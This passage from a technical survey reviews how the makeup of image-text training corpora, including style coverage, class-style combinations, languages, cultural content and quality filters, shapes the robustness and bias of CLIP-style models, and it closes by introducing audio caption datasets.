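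Mixing YFCC15M and LAION gave effective robustness between the levels for each source alone, rather than combining their strengths. This held both for 7.5 million pairs from each source, compared with 15 million from either one, and for all 30 million pairs together. Changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one level to the other. Small image classifiers trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and a related set, CINIC-10, showed the same pattern. Effective robustness compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy, so a bigger mixture can still be more accurate on both ImageNet and the shifted test set. Because the sources differ in subjects, captions and styles, the experiment does not identify which difference matters.

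### Removing close matches, then a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well because its training corpus contains images very similar to the test images. They began with LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar than that, so the remaining corpus was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set is.

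Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch took out 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on that test from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, which shows 200 classes as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Udandarao and colleagues' frequency trend also still held after similar images were removed.

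Similarity still matters for individual images. The model recognised 35% of test sketches with no close match in the corpus and 69% of those with near-copies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet-based tests did about as well on those tests as one trained on the full 200 million.

Their pruning left many sketches in the corpus, including sketches of other animals and objects. A model might have learned what sketches look like from those and what dogs look like from photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the style itself in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At a threshold where 98% of the images classified as renditions were classified correctly,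 at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions. The pruned corpus from 2023 still contained at least 6.4%.

The training sets, each with 57 million image-text pairs, used only the confidently sorted images. The table shows average accuracy on test sets with images of the wrong style removed.

| Training set | Natural images, % | Renditions, % |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
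| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random LAION images, and this ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pairs.

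The random sample did nearly as well as the set with 13 million renditions, although it contains only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the first few million renditions, though the random sample also has many ambiguous images, some with drawn or painted elements. The best proportion is less clear because the paper's text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption reverses the ratio, so only an equal mix fits both.

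These results show that CLIP needs a training corpus that covers a style to do well on that style. The added renditions probably include many of the tested classes, so it is unclear whether the corpus also needs to include every subject in that style.

### Choosing the styles and subjects

Kempf and colleagues controlled both. They combined ImageNet-Captions with DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw", which consists of simple doodles. They set aside 15 classes, including axe, banana, lion and saxophone, and tested each style apart from photographs in turn. When the test style was sketches, the four training sets were:

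- **Photographs only:** photographs of all the classes.
- **Unseen style:** photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles of all the classes, but no sketches.
- **Partly seen style, low diversity:** photographs of all the classes, and sketches of the 330 classes not set aside.
- **Partly seen style, high diversity:** photographs, the four other styles, and sketches of the 330 classes.

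These training sets therefore all included photographs of bananas but no sketches of them. The test used only sketches of the 15 classes, with all 345 class names as possible answers, so random guessing would be about 0.3% accurate. Kempf and colleagues kept the training sets similar in size by using fewer images from each style when they added styles. They also trained models on sets that included the missing sketches, to measure how much leaving them out reduced accuracy.

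The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, on the 15 classes in each test style.

| Training set | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| unseen style | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| partly seen, low diversity | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| partly seen, high diversity | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
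| fully seen, low diversity | 37.2 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 50.3 |
| fully seen, high diversity | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on unseen sketches by 10.6 points and on unseen clip art by 7.1. It made no difference to accuracy on paintings, perhaps because many paintings are about as detailed as photographs and the model could already use what it had learned from photographs.

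The choice of styles mattered as well as their number. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly reduced it. Adding sketches helped most with clip art. Part of the benefit of wide coverage therefore comes from including styles that resemble the test images.

Wide coverage did not make up for missing combinations of class and style. Of the two high-diversity sets without sketches of the 15 classes, the better one still scored 14.2 points below the set that included them. As Kempf and colleagues added the missing images, accuracy for most styles rose roughly in proportion to the number added, but the gap closed only once they had added them all.

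Adding the other styles lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.3% to 44.3% when the training set already included sketches of all the classes, probably because its fixed size left room for fewer sketches. For a dataset of fixed size, adding styles therefore improves accuracy on combinations the dataset lacks but reduces it on those it already covers.

Captions do not explain most of these results, since supervised classifiers trained on the same images also improved when the training set had more styles. When the test style was entirely unseen, the classifiers were more accurate than CLIP on every style except sketches. CLIP was more accurate when the style was partly seen. On sketches in the high-diversity set, for example, CLIP reached 28.1% and the classifiers 22.2%.

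### When a partly seen style does worse than an unseen one

In the table, models that had seen 330 classes in a given style, such as sketches, usually did no better on the other 15 classes in that style than models that had never seen the style. At low diversity, adding sketches of the 330 classes to photographs left accuracy on the other 15 almost unchanged, and adding clip art or paintings in the same way lowered it by about 3 points. At high diversity, having seen the style for the 330 classes went with lower accuracy for infographics, doodles and sketches, and slightly higher accuracy for clip art and paintings. Some of these differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The losses are clearest for clip art and paintings at low diversity and for doodles at high diversity.

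Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the 330 classes. The contrastive loss makes this easy to learn. Whenever a sketch shares a batch with a photograph of a banana, the loss pushes the sketch away from the banana's caption, and no pair ever pulls a sketch towards that caption. Other pairs do pull sketches towards the captions of the 330 classes, so when tested on a sketch of a banana, the model favours those captions over the correct one.

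To test this, they replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches of ImageNet classes that were not among the possible answers. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but no answer had an advantage. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with low diversity and from 28.1% to 36.9% with high diversity. The high-diversity result is 6.8 points above the result for a wholly unseen style and 7.4 points below the result with the missing sketches included.

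The replacement also changed the number and kind of subjects that the model saw as sketches, which alone could have raised accuracy. So Kempf and colleagues kept the new sketches and removed the old ones a few classes at a time. Accuracy rose fairly steadily as fewer of the sketched classes were possible answers. Supervised classifiers had the same weakness. Their accuracy was 27.4% with no sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the 330 classes, and 30.1% with sketches of the replacement classes.

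A web corpus probably contains far more drawings of common subjects than of rare ones. A model trained on it may mistake a sketch of a rare subject for a common one, even if it recognises photographs of both. Balancing subjects across the whole corpus would not prevent this if the drawings were still unbalanced.

Larger base corpora partly changed the result. The next table gives the percentages for the same experiment with CC3M and CC12M in place of ImageNet-Captions.

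| Base corpus and test style | Photographs only | Unseen style | Partly seen, low diversity | Partly seen, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, clip art | 32.2 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| CC3M, sketches | 31.5 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| CC12M, clip art | 39.6 | 46.1 | 38.5 | 48.7 |
| CC12M, sketches | 48.3 | 51.2 | 41.7 | 51.7 |

With CC12M and high diversity, accuracy on both tests was higher when the style was partly seen than when it was unseen. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the sketches and clip art already in CC12M. Because of these images, the "photographs only" and "unseen style" sets built with CC12M also contained some of the test style. At low diversity, adding sketches of the 330 classes still lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, so a larger corpus does not remove the problem.

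### Shared features and the failure on doodles

Kempf and colleagues also examined whether their CC12M models use the same features for different styles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the models' image vectors and compared the strongest 5 to 20 features for each of the 15 classes across styles. Compared with training on photographs only, training on other styles increased the overlap in these features by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. Models that recognised unseen combinations better therefore represented a sketch of a lion more like a lion in other styles.

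Doodles were the exception in every experiment. In the partly seen, high-diversity set, the model was 50.7% accurate on doodles of classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7% accurate on doodles of other classes. It had learned to recognise doodles without connecting them to what it had learned from other styles. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) also reports that an existing CLIP model has low zero-shot accuracy on these doodles, which suggests that ordinary web data does not solve the problem.

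The captions were one possible cause. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a banana", which might have encouraged the model to separate doodles from other styles. When Kempf and colleagues described the style only with neutral words such as "image" and "picture", the vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

They then compared the steps that lead to the final vectors. For each class and style, they identified the 10% of neurons in each layer that most affected the model's answer, and the three earlier neurons that most influenced each of these. Together these form a circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, circuits for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with 0.268 for the remaining styles. Doodles also shared the fewest important neurons with other styles.

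Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model needs to share both features and circuits across styles to recognise new combinations. The evidence fits this conclusion, but it only compares six styles in trained models. Doodles look very different from the other images, which could cause both the separate circuits and the errors. A stronger test would make a model share more of its circuits across styles and check whether accuracy improved.

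### Why most combinations are missing

A corpus can cover every subject and every style but lack most combinations of the two. In this grid, a tick means the corpus has images of that subject in that style.

| | Photograph | Sketch | Painting | Clip art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ✓ | | | |
| Axe | | ✓ | | |
| Lion | | | ✓ | |
| Banana | | | | ✓ |

A corpus can include all four subjects and all four styles but only 4 of their 16 combinations. If those four combinations have equal numbers of images, the subjects and styles are also perfectly balanced. With 1,000 subjects and 20 styles, 1,000 combinations could include every subject and every style and still leave out 95% of the possible combinations.

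The number of combinations grows even faster when counting which objects appear together in an image. A set of 1,000 objects has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. A dataset of 500 images with two objects each could include every object but only 0.1% of the pairs.

Larger corpora fill these gaps slowly. If two words appear in n₁ and n₂ of N captions and are unrelated, the expected number of captions with both is

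$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{N}$$

If words were distributed independently across 400 million image-caption pairs, two words that each appeared in 10,000 captions would appear together in 0.25 captions on average, and about 78% of such word combinations would never occur. Each word would have to appear in about 20,000 captions for the two to appear together once on average. In real captions, related words such as "dog" and "leash" appear together far more often than this, which leaves other combinations rarer than chance would predict.

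Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, examined which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M and found most of the possible pairs missing. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never appear.

### How many combinations a model needs to see

Uselis and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps with simple images that varied in two labelled properties, such as a digit and its colour. Each property had n possible values, and the training set included k combinations for each value. They trained ordinary classifiers from scratch, so the results are only indirect evidence about CLIP.

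When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training combination, quadrupling the number of training images barely helped. The models remained nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on new ones was 60–80% lower. Training on more of the possible combinations did help, though on most of the datasets accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% only after training had covered at least three-quarters of them.

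In theory, a model could manage with much less. Suppose the vector for an image is the sum of one part for its subject and one for its style. The model can then work out a combination it has never seen:

$$v(\text{banana, sketch})=v(\text{banana, photo})+v(\text{dog, sketch})-v(\text{dog, photo})$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that, if vectors add up exactly like this and the parts are independent, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every other combination right. With 100 subjects and 100 styles, that is 200 of the 10,000 combinations. The networks they trained developed this additive structure only after training on most of the combinations. Existing CLIP models partly have this structure. When the researchers worked out the parts from two combinations per value, CLIP identified some properties, such as colour, with more than 90% accuracy but did much worse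 on others.

Object combinations in ordinary photographs seem easier, since the models Wiedemer and colleagues tested retrieved new combinations almost as well as familiar ones. New combinations were also common, making up 17–44% of the caption queries and 89–98% of the image queries, depending on the corpus. The share was higher for images because they often show background objects that captions leave out.

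These test examples may be less new than they seem, because a scene with five objects counts as new even if every two of them have appeared together many times. The objects also occupy different parts of the picture, so a model can recognise each one separately. If it does, its chance of matching two objects is the product of its chances of matching each one, which is why Wiedemer and colleagues summarise frequencies with a geometric mean. A style, however, changes the appearance of the object itself, so no part of a sketched banana looks like a photograph. This may be why Kempf and colleagues found a larger loss.

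Qu and Xie used a stricter measure, the pointwise mutual information between pairs of words. They included the 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M captions. The measure's correlation with accuracy was 0.97 on their generated images and 0.75 on photographs with pasted objects. Accuracy differed by only 14 points between the most and least usual pairs, so the 0.97 correlation must describe averages over groups of images, and individual results vary much more. When they averaged the measure over all the pairs of words in an image's caption, the gap grew to 18 points, so the other things in the scene also affect accuracy.

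The effect carries over to systems that use CLIP as a component. LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, was 15 points less accurate on questions with the most unusual pairs of words than on those with the most usual pairs. This held for two sets of questions about images, one of which focused on reading text in the images.

Qu and Xie also tried to supply the missing combinations by training CLIP further on ImageNet photographs with other objects pasted in, including some unusual pairs. On new images made in the same way, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual pairs shrank from 10 points to 1. On the generated images, where the objects appear together in a natural scene, this training made almost no difference compared with training on unedited photographs.

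## Languages and cultures: coverage that ImageNet does not measure

ImageNet's photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, so a corpus can lose much of its data about the rest of the world without reducing a model's accuracy on ImageNet. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that going from 10 to 100 billion pairs added 0.7 points on ImageNet but 5.4 points on guessing the country of a household photograph. A common quality filter slightly raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered accuracy on cultural tests. However, adding other languages to an English corpus lowers accuracy on the standard tests unless the model is large and trains for longer.

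### One, ten and a hundred billion pairs

Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web in many languages. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language. They then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs and trained separate SigLIP models on each of the three datasets. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, which meant one pass over the full dataset, ten over the 10-billion sample and 100 over the 1-billion sample.

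Random sampling keeps the proportions of concepts about the same. A concept that appears in one of every 10 million pairs has about 100 examples in the smallest corpus and 10,000 in the largest, but each model trains on it about 10,000 times. The comparison therefore holds balance and exposure constant and changes only the number of different examples.

The cultural tests use three image collections. Dollar Street shows household objects from 63 countries and records each household's income. GeoDE shows 40 kinds of object from six world regions, and GLDv2 shows landmarks. In some tests, the model names the object or landmark. In others, called geolocalisation, a simple classifier guesses where a photograph comes from, after training on the image vectors of ten labelled images per place. To test languages, Wang and colleagues used Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 images with captions in 36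 languages. They counted Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource languages, meaning that little web text exists in them.

The table gives accuracy or recall at 1, in per cent, for the largest encoder, ViT-H/14.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.5 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| COCO, finding captions | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
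| COCO, finding images | 35.1 | 39.7 | 40.7 |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| GeoDE, naming objects | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GLDv2, naming landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Retrieval, high-resource languages | 46.6 | 56.9 | 58.2 |
| Retrieval, low-resource languages | 13.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 |

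Wang and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not significantly change scores on the Western-centred tests (p = 0.9) but significantly improved scores on the cultural ones (p = 0.002). Most of the cultural gain came from geolocalisation, while accuracy on the three naming tests rose by an average of 0.9 points, about as much as on ImageNet. Guessing which country a kitchen is in requires image vectors that keep local detail, but it doesn't require the names of the objects in the kitchen. The extra 90 billion pairs therefore seem to have improved the image vectors more than the model's vocabulary.

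The gains for rare languages depend on how many different pairs each language has. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the web pages, or roughly 360,000 pairs in the smallest corpus and 36 million in the largest. Recall for Telugu captions was 3.6% with the smallest corpus, 26.9% with the middle one and 34.7% with the largest. With the smallest corpus, recall was 4.2% after 10 billion samples and did not improve after another 90 billion samples of the same pairs. For Maori, at 0.001% of pages, recall stayed near 1% even with the largest corpus.

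### What quality filters removed

Wang and colleagues also compared three corpora of 5 billion pairs, using the ViT-L/16 encoder. The first was a random sample of English pairs, the second held the English pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as the best matches, and the third held pairs selected by a classifier they had trained on web data to recognise matching captions. The next table compares the first two, with the average over the six cultural tests in the last columns.

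| Samples seen, billions | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, CLIP filter | Cultural tests, random | Cultural tests, CLIP filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 39.2 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 47.6 | 43.1 |
| 30 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 50.5 | 45.0 |

As training went on, the CLIP filter's advantage on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4, while its disadvantage on the cultural tests grew from 0.8 points to 5.5. A laboratory that chose its filter from short runs scored on ImageNet would pick the CLIP filter and miss most of its disadvantage on the cultural tests.

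A likely cause is that CLIP gives high scores to pairs whose content it has learned to match. An accurate caption for a dish that CLIP has never learned to recognise can score as badly as a wrong caption for a familiar dish. The filter lowered naming accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on each of the three tests, but it lowered accuracy in guessing the country by about 10 points on both Dollar Street and GeoDE.

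Filtering with the classifier did more harm. After 30 billion training samples, the model trained on the classifier's selection named 29.8% of landmarks correctly, compared with 55.8% for the model trained on the random sample. It was also 2.1 points worse on ImageNet but better at naming household objects (52.9% against 50.6%), so filters differ in what they remove.

### The cost of keeping only English captions

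CLIP, MetaCLIP and many later models were trained only on image-text pairs with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured the effect by training SigLIP models on three versions of one web corpus. The first kept only the English pairs, the second kept every language, and the third was the second with all captions machine-translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion samples, and the results are percentages averaged over three runs.

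| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding captions | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding images | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MaRVL, concepts from five non-Western languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| GLDv2, naming landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |

The English-only model mistook Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. In Dollar Street, its accuracy was 29.9% for objects from the poorest households and 32.5 points higher for those from the richest. Training on the translated global corpus narrowed this gap to 27.4 points.

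These results also provide the strongest argument for English-only data. With the smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, removing the language filter lowered scores by 3.6 points on ImageNet and 3.5 to 4.8 on COCO. Translation recovered some of the ImageNet loss but none of the COCO loss, so having to learn many languages doesn't fully explain the losses. With a fixed number of training samples, including images from elsewhere leaves fewer samples of the scenes that COCO tests.

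A curator can reduce this trade-off by giving English pairs extra weight. When Pouget and colleagues mixed five parts of English data with one part of translated global data, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, nearly matching the English-only model, and 46.4% on landmarks, 2.6 points above it. Training on global data first and finishing on English also worked, but the reverse order gave lower ImageNet accuracy for the same landmark accuracy. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026) similarly combines about 1.75 million pairs chosen for Southeast Asian languages, which improve multilingual retrieval, with CC12M, which helps preserve general recognition.

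### Word lists for 300 languages

In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended MetaCLIP's word-list balancing to the whole web. They built separate lists for more than 300 languages from Wikipedia and from versions of WordNet in 31 languages. After a program identifies a caption's language, the algorithm matches the caption only against that language's list. Separate lists avoid confusion between, for example, the German word "mit" ("with") and the English abbreviation MIT.

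The threshold that separates common entries from rare ones also has to differ between languages. English MetaCLIP used 170,000 matches for its largest corpus. In a language whose commonest word has 100,000 matches, that threshold would keep every pair and balance nothing. Chuang and colleagues instead hold constant the share of matches that belong to rare entries:

$$p=\frac{\sum_{e:\,n_e<t}n_e}{\sum_{e}n_e}$$

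Here n_e is the number of matches for entry e, and t is the threshold. They first calculate p at the English threshold, where it is about 6%, and then find the t that gives each other language the same p.

Suppose a language has a million matches in total. The algorithm sorts the language's entries from rarest to most common and adds up their matches until the sum reaches 60,000. If the entry at that point has 300 matches, the threshold is 300.

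Chuang and colleagues tested these choices with the small ViT-B/32 encoder and about 13 billion samples. Babel-ImageNet is ImageNet with its class names translated into 280 languages.

| Captions | Word lists | Thresholds | ImageNet, % | Babel-ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | one | 67.5 | – |
| all languages | English | one | 66.9 | – |
| all languages | all, merged | one | 62.1 | 31.2 |
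| all languages | all, separate | one | 61.1 | 31.5 |
| all languages | all, separate | one per language | 64.7 | 31.5 |

Separate thresholds raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points and left Babel-ImageNet unchanged. They mainly helped English, probably because the single threshold admitted so many captions with common foreign words that these displaced English pairs. Even with separate thresholds, the small model remained 2.8 points below the English-only model.

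### When other languages help English

Chuang and colleagues removed this loss by also training for more samples and using larger encoders. English captions make up about 44% of the worldwide corpus, so training for the usual number of samples would include less than half as many English pairs as before. They trained for 2.3 times as many samples to restore the original number of English pairs.

| Encoder | Corpus | Samples seen, billions | ImageNet, % | Average over 37 tests, % | Landmarks, % |
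|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 | 79.5 | 66.0 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | worldwide | 29 | 78.8 | 63.5 | – |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 | 80.4 | 68.7 | 52.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | non-English | 17 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | worldwide | 13 | 79.5 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | worldwide | 29 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 69.0 |

With the longer training, worldwide data lowered English accuracy for ViT-L/14 but raised it for the larger ViT-H/14. So if the number of English samples stays the same, whether the extra languages help or hurt depends on model size. At 13 billion samples, even ViT-H/14 lost 0.9 points on ImageNet.

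Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data benefit each other in a large enough model. But their best model also had more than twice as much training as the English one, and they did not train an English-only model on 29 billion samples. Part of the 0.9-point gain could therefore come from longer training.

The gain is much clearer on landmarks, where replacing the English corpus with the worldwide one raised accuracy by 13 points at the same number of samples. On Dollar Street, however, both models named 37.2% of the objects correctly. A model can only guess the name of a landmark it has never seen, because each landmark has its own name and appearance, but a stove in Nigeria looks somewhat like the stoves in any corpus. Dollar Street's labels also overlap, which limits the possible gain from better data.

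### Choosing data by an ImageNet score

When the training budget is fixed, narrowing a dataset's coverage can raise ImageNet scores. Suppose 40% of a pool shows things on a test's list and 60% shows other things. If a filter drops half of the second group, the first group's share rises to 57%, so the model trains on each listed concept about 43% more often. Its test score will probably rise, but the score will not show what the filter dropped.

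Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) measured both coverage and accuracy for Japanese data in *WAON*. They built a corpus of 155 million image-text pairs from Japanese web pages and a test of 374 Japanese subjects, such as the Shiba Inu and Tokyo Tower. They compared the corpus with two derived from LAION-5B, one with captions originally in Japanese and one with English captions translated into Japanese. They applied the same match filter to all three, took 10 million pairs from each and trained OpenAI's CLIP further on each sample for the same number of steps.

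| Source of the pairs | Subjects named at least once | Median captions per subject | Japanese subjects, % accuracy | ImageNet with Japanese labels, % accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAON | 96% | 608 | 70.2 | 23.2 |
| LAION, Japanese captions | 96% | 820 | 65.2 | 19.7 |
| LAION, translated from English | 88% | 67 | 40.1 | 29.0 |

Choosing a corpus by ImageNet results alone would favour the translated captions, which are by far the worst for Japanese subjects. Coverage without a minimum count barely reveals this weakness, because the translated corpus still names 88% of the subjects. The number of captions per subject distinguishes the translated corpus from the other two much better, but it doesn't fully explain accuracy. WAON mentions the typical subject less often than the Japanese part of LAION but gives higher accuracy.

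The differences were smaller for SigLIP 2, which was already trained on many languages. Translated captions lowered its accuracy on Japanese subjects from 87.8% to 85.7%, while WAON raised it to 91.6%.

Translation helped in Pouget and colleagues' study because they translated captions from around the world into English, which kept the images of other places. It hurt in this study because the translated Japanese captions still describe images that English speakers put online. Coverage of a culture therefore depends more on where the images come from than on the language of the captions.

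A test with many languages can also miss cultural coverage. On Crossmodal-3600 with English captions, Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their three corpora. They looked at the images and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 images for the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

### Languages that stay rare

Separate thresholds balance the words within each language but still leave some languages with much more data than others. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this imbalance. The seven low-resource languages together account for 0.8% of pages in their corpus. They repeated pairs from these languages until each supplied 1% of the training samples, and filled the other 93% from the original corpus.

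| Corpus, ViT-L/16 | Low-resource retrieval, % | High-resource retrieval, % | ImageNet, % | Cultural tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 22.9 | 53.3 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| 10 billion, rebalanced | 28.0 | 52.5 | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| 100 billion | 25.0 | 54.6 | 71.5 | 56.0 |
| 100 billion, rebalanced | 29.9 | 54.3 | 71.2 | 56.7 |

For low-resource languages, rebalancing 10 billion pairs helped more than collecting ten times as many. The benefit varied by language. With the largest corpus, retrieval recall for Swahili captions rose from 20.5% to 34.2%, while Hindi, which already had more data, did not improve. The cultural scores hardly changed, so improving a corpus's language balance may not improve its cultural coverage much.

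Current models still perform much worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested MetaCLIP 2 on 1,000 images from Crossmodal-3600. The model matched 78.1% of images to the right caption in six high-resource languages, but only 44.1% in five low-resource ones. SigLIP 2 scored 63.3% and 21.7%.

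Han and colleagues then looked for where the text encoder fails. The encoder gathers a caption's meaning into one vector, which it updates layer by layer. Three layers before the end, they replaced this vector with the one from the English version of the same caption. Recall for Swahili in MetaCLIP 2 rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. Using the vector from an unrelated English caption lowered average recall on the low-resource languages to 7.7%, so the gain depends on the caption's content, not just its language.

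The image encoder therefore already represented most of these pictures well enough, and the problem was how the model processed Swahili. For such pictures, more Swahili captions might help where more images would not. Retraining only the first three or four layers of the text encoder on translated captions raised recall for low-resource languages by 9.6 points in one model and 17.1 in the other. Han and colleagues do not settle why the gap arises during training, but possible causes include too little data and the way the model splits words into pieces.

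### Scale and social bias

More data did not reduce gender bias in the hundred-billion-pair study. Wang and colleagues used ViT-H/14 models to classify random ImageNet images as either "Male" or "Female". The models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs assigned "Male" to 86.8%, 85.0% and 86.6% of images, respectively. The models' associations between gender and occupations, such as "secretary" and "manager", did not weaken either. This is unsurprising because a larger random sample of the web has the same proportions as a smaller one.

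Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that scale reduced differences in accuracy between groups. For ViT-H/14, the gap between world regions on GeoDE fell from 3.6 to 2.7 points, but the gap between rich and poor households on Dollar Street was 32.2 points with the smallest corpus and 32.1 with the largest. Pouget and colleagues narrowed the Dollar Street gap more, by 5.1 points, when they changed which pairs the corpus contained by adding captions translated from other languages.

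Filtering can reduce one kind of bias while narrowing cultural coverage. The choice between "Male" and "Female" was 31 points away from an even split with the random English sample, 14 with the CLIP filter and 36 with the classifier.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public models on a different problem, the tendency to rely on misleading context. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify a car as an urban or a country type when it is pasted onto a city or country background beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The score is accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

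| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training corpus | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Two models with ImageNet accuracy of about 83% scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. When only encoder size changed, larger encoders averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, though almost as many improved on UrbanCars as got worse.

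The choice of corpus mattered more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set of about 2 billion pairs, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered web corpus of 2.5 billion pairs averaged 54.1%. The averages cover different model designs, and DFNDR-2B adds extra training signals to its pairs, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the difference to curation alone.

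## Audio caption datasets from AudioCaps to ACAVCaps

Audio-text models such as CLAP learn from far fewer sources than image-text models. Most captioned sound comes from YouTube or Freesound, a site for sharing recordings. The main tests, including AudioCaps, use clips from the same two sites, so their scores are rarely zero-shot. Three recent studies compare the variety of words in captions with model results. In the one study that held the recordings fixed, training on many differently worded captions per clip raised recall at 5 on AudioCaps from 71.6% to 79.5%. No audio study seems to have counted how often each sound occurs in a corpus and compared the counts with accuracy.

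### Where audio captions come from

Many audio datasets build on AudioSet, which Google released in 2017. It has 2.1 million ten-second YouTube clips, which people labelled with 527 kinds of sound. The labels come from an ontology, a tree of categories whose main branches include human sounds, animals, music and natural sounds. AudioSet has no captions, so researchers often turn its labels into sentences. *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen et al., 2022) uses both a fixed template beginning "The sound of" and a language model that writes a sentence around the labels. Such captions rarely name a sound outside the ontology.

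| Dataset | Clips | Source of the audio | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | about 51,000 | AudioSet | people, one caption per training clip |
| Clotho | about 6,000 | Freesound | people, five captions per clip |
| WavCaps | 403,050 | Freesound, BBC Sound Effects, SoundBible, AudioSet | ChatGPT, from web descriptions |
| LAION-Audio-630K | 633,526 | eight public websites | mostly web descriptions |

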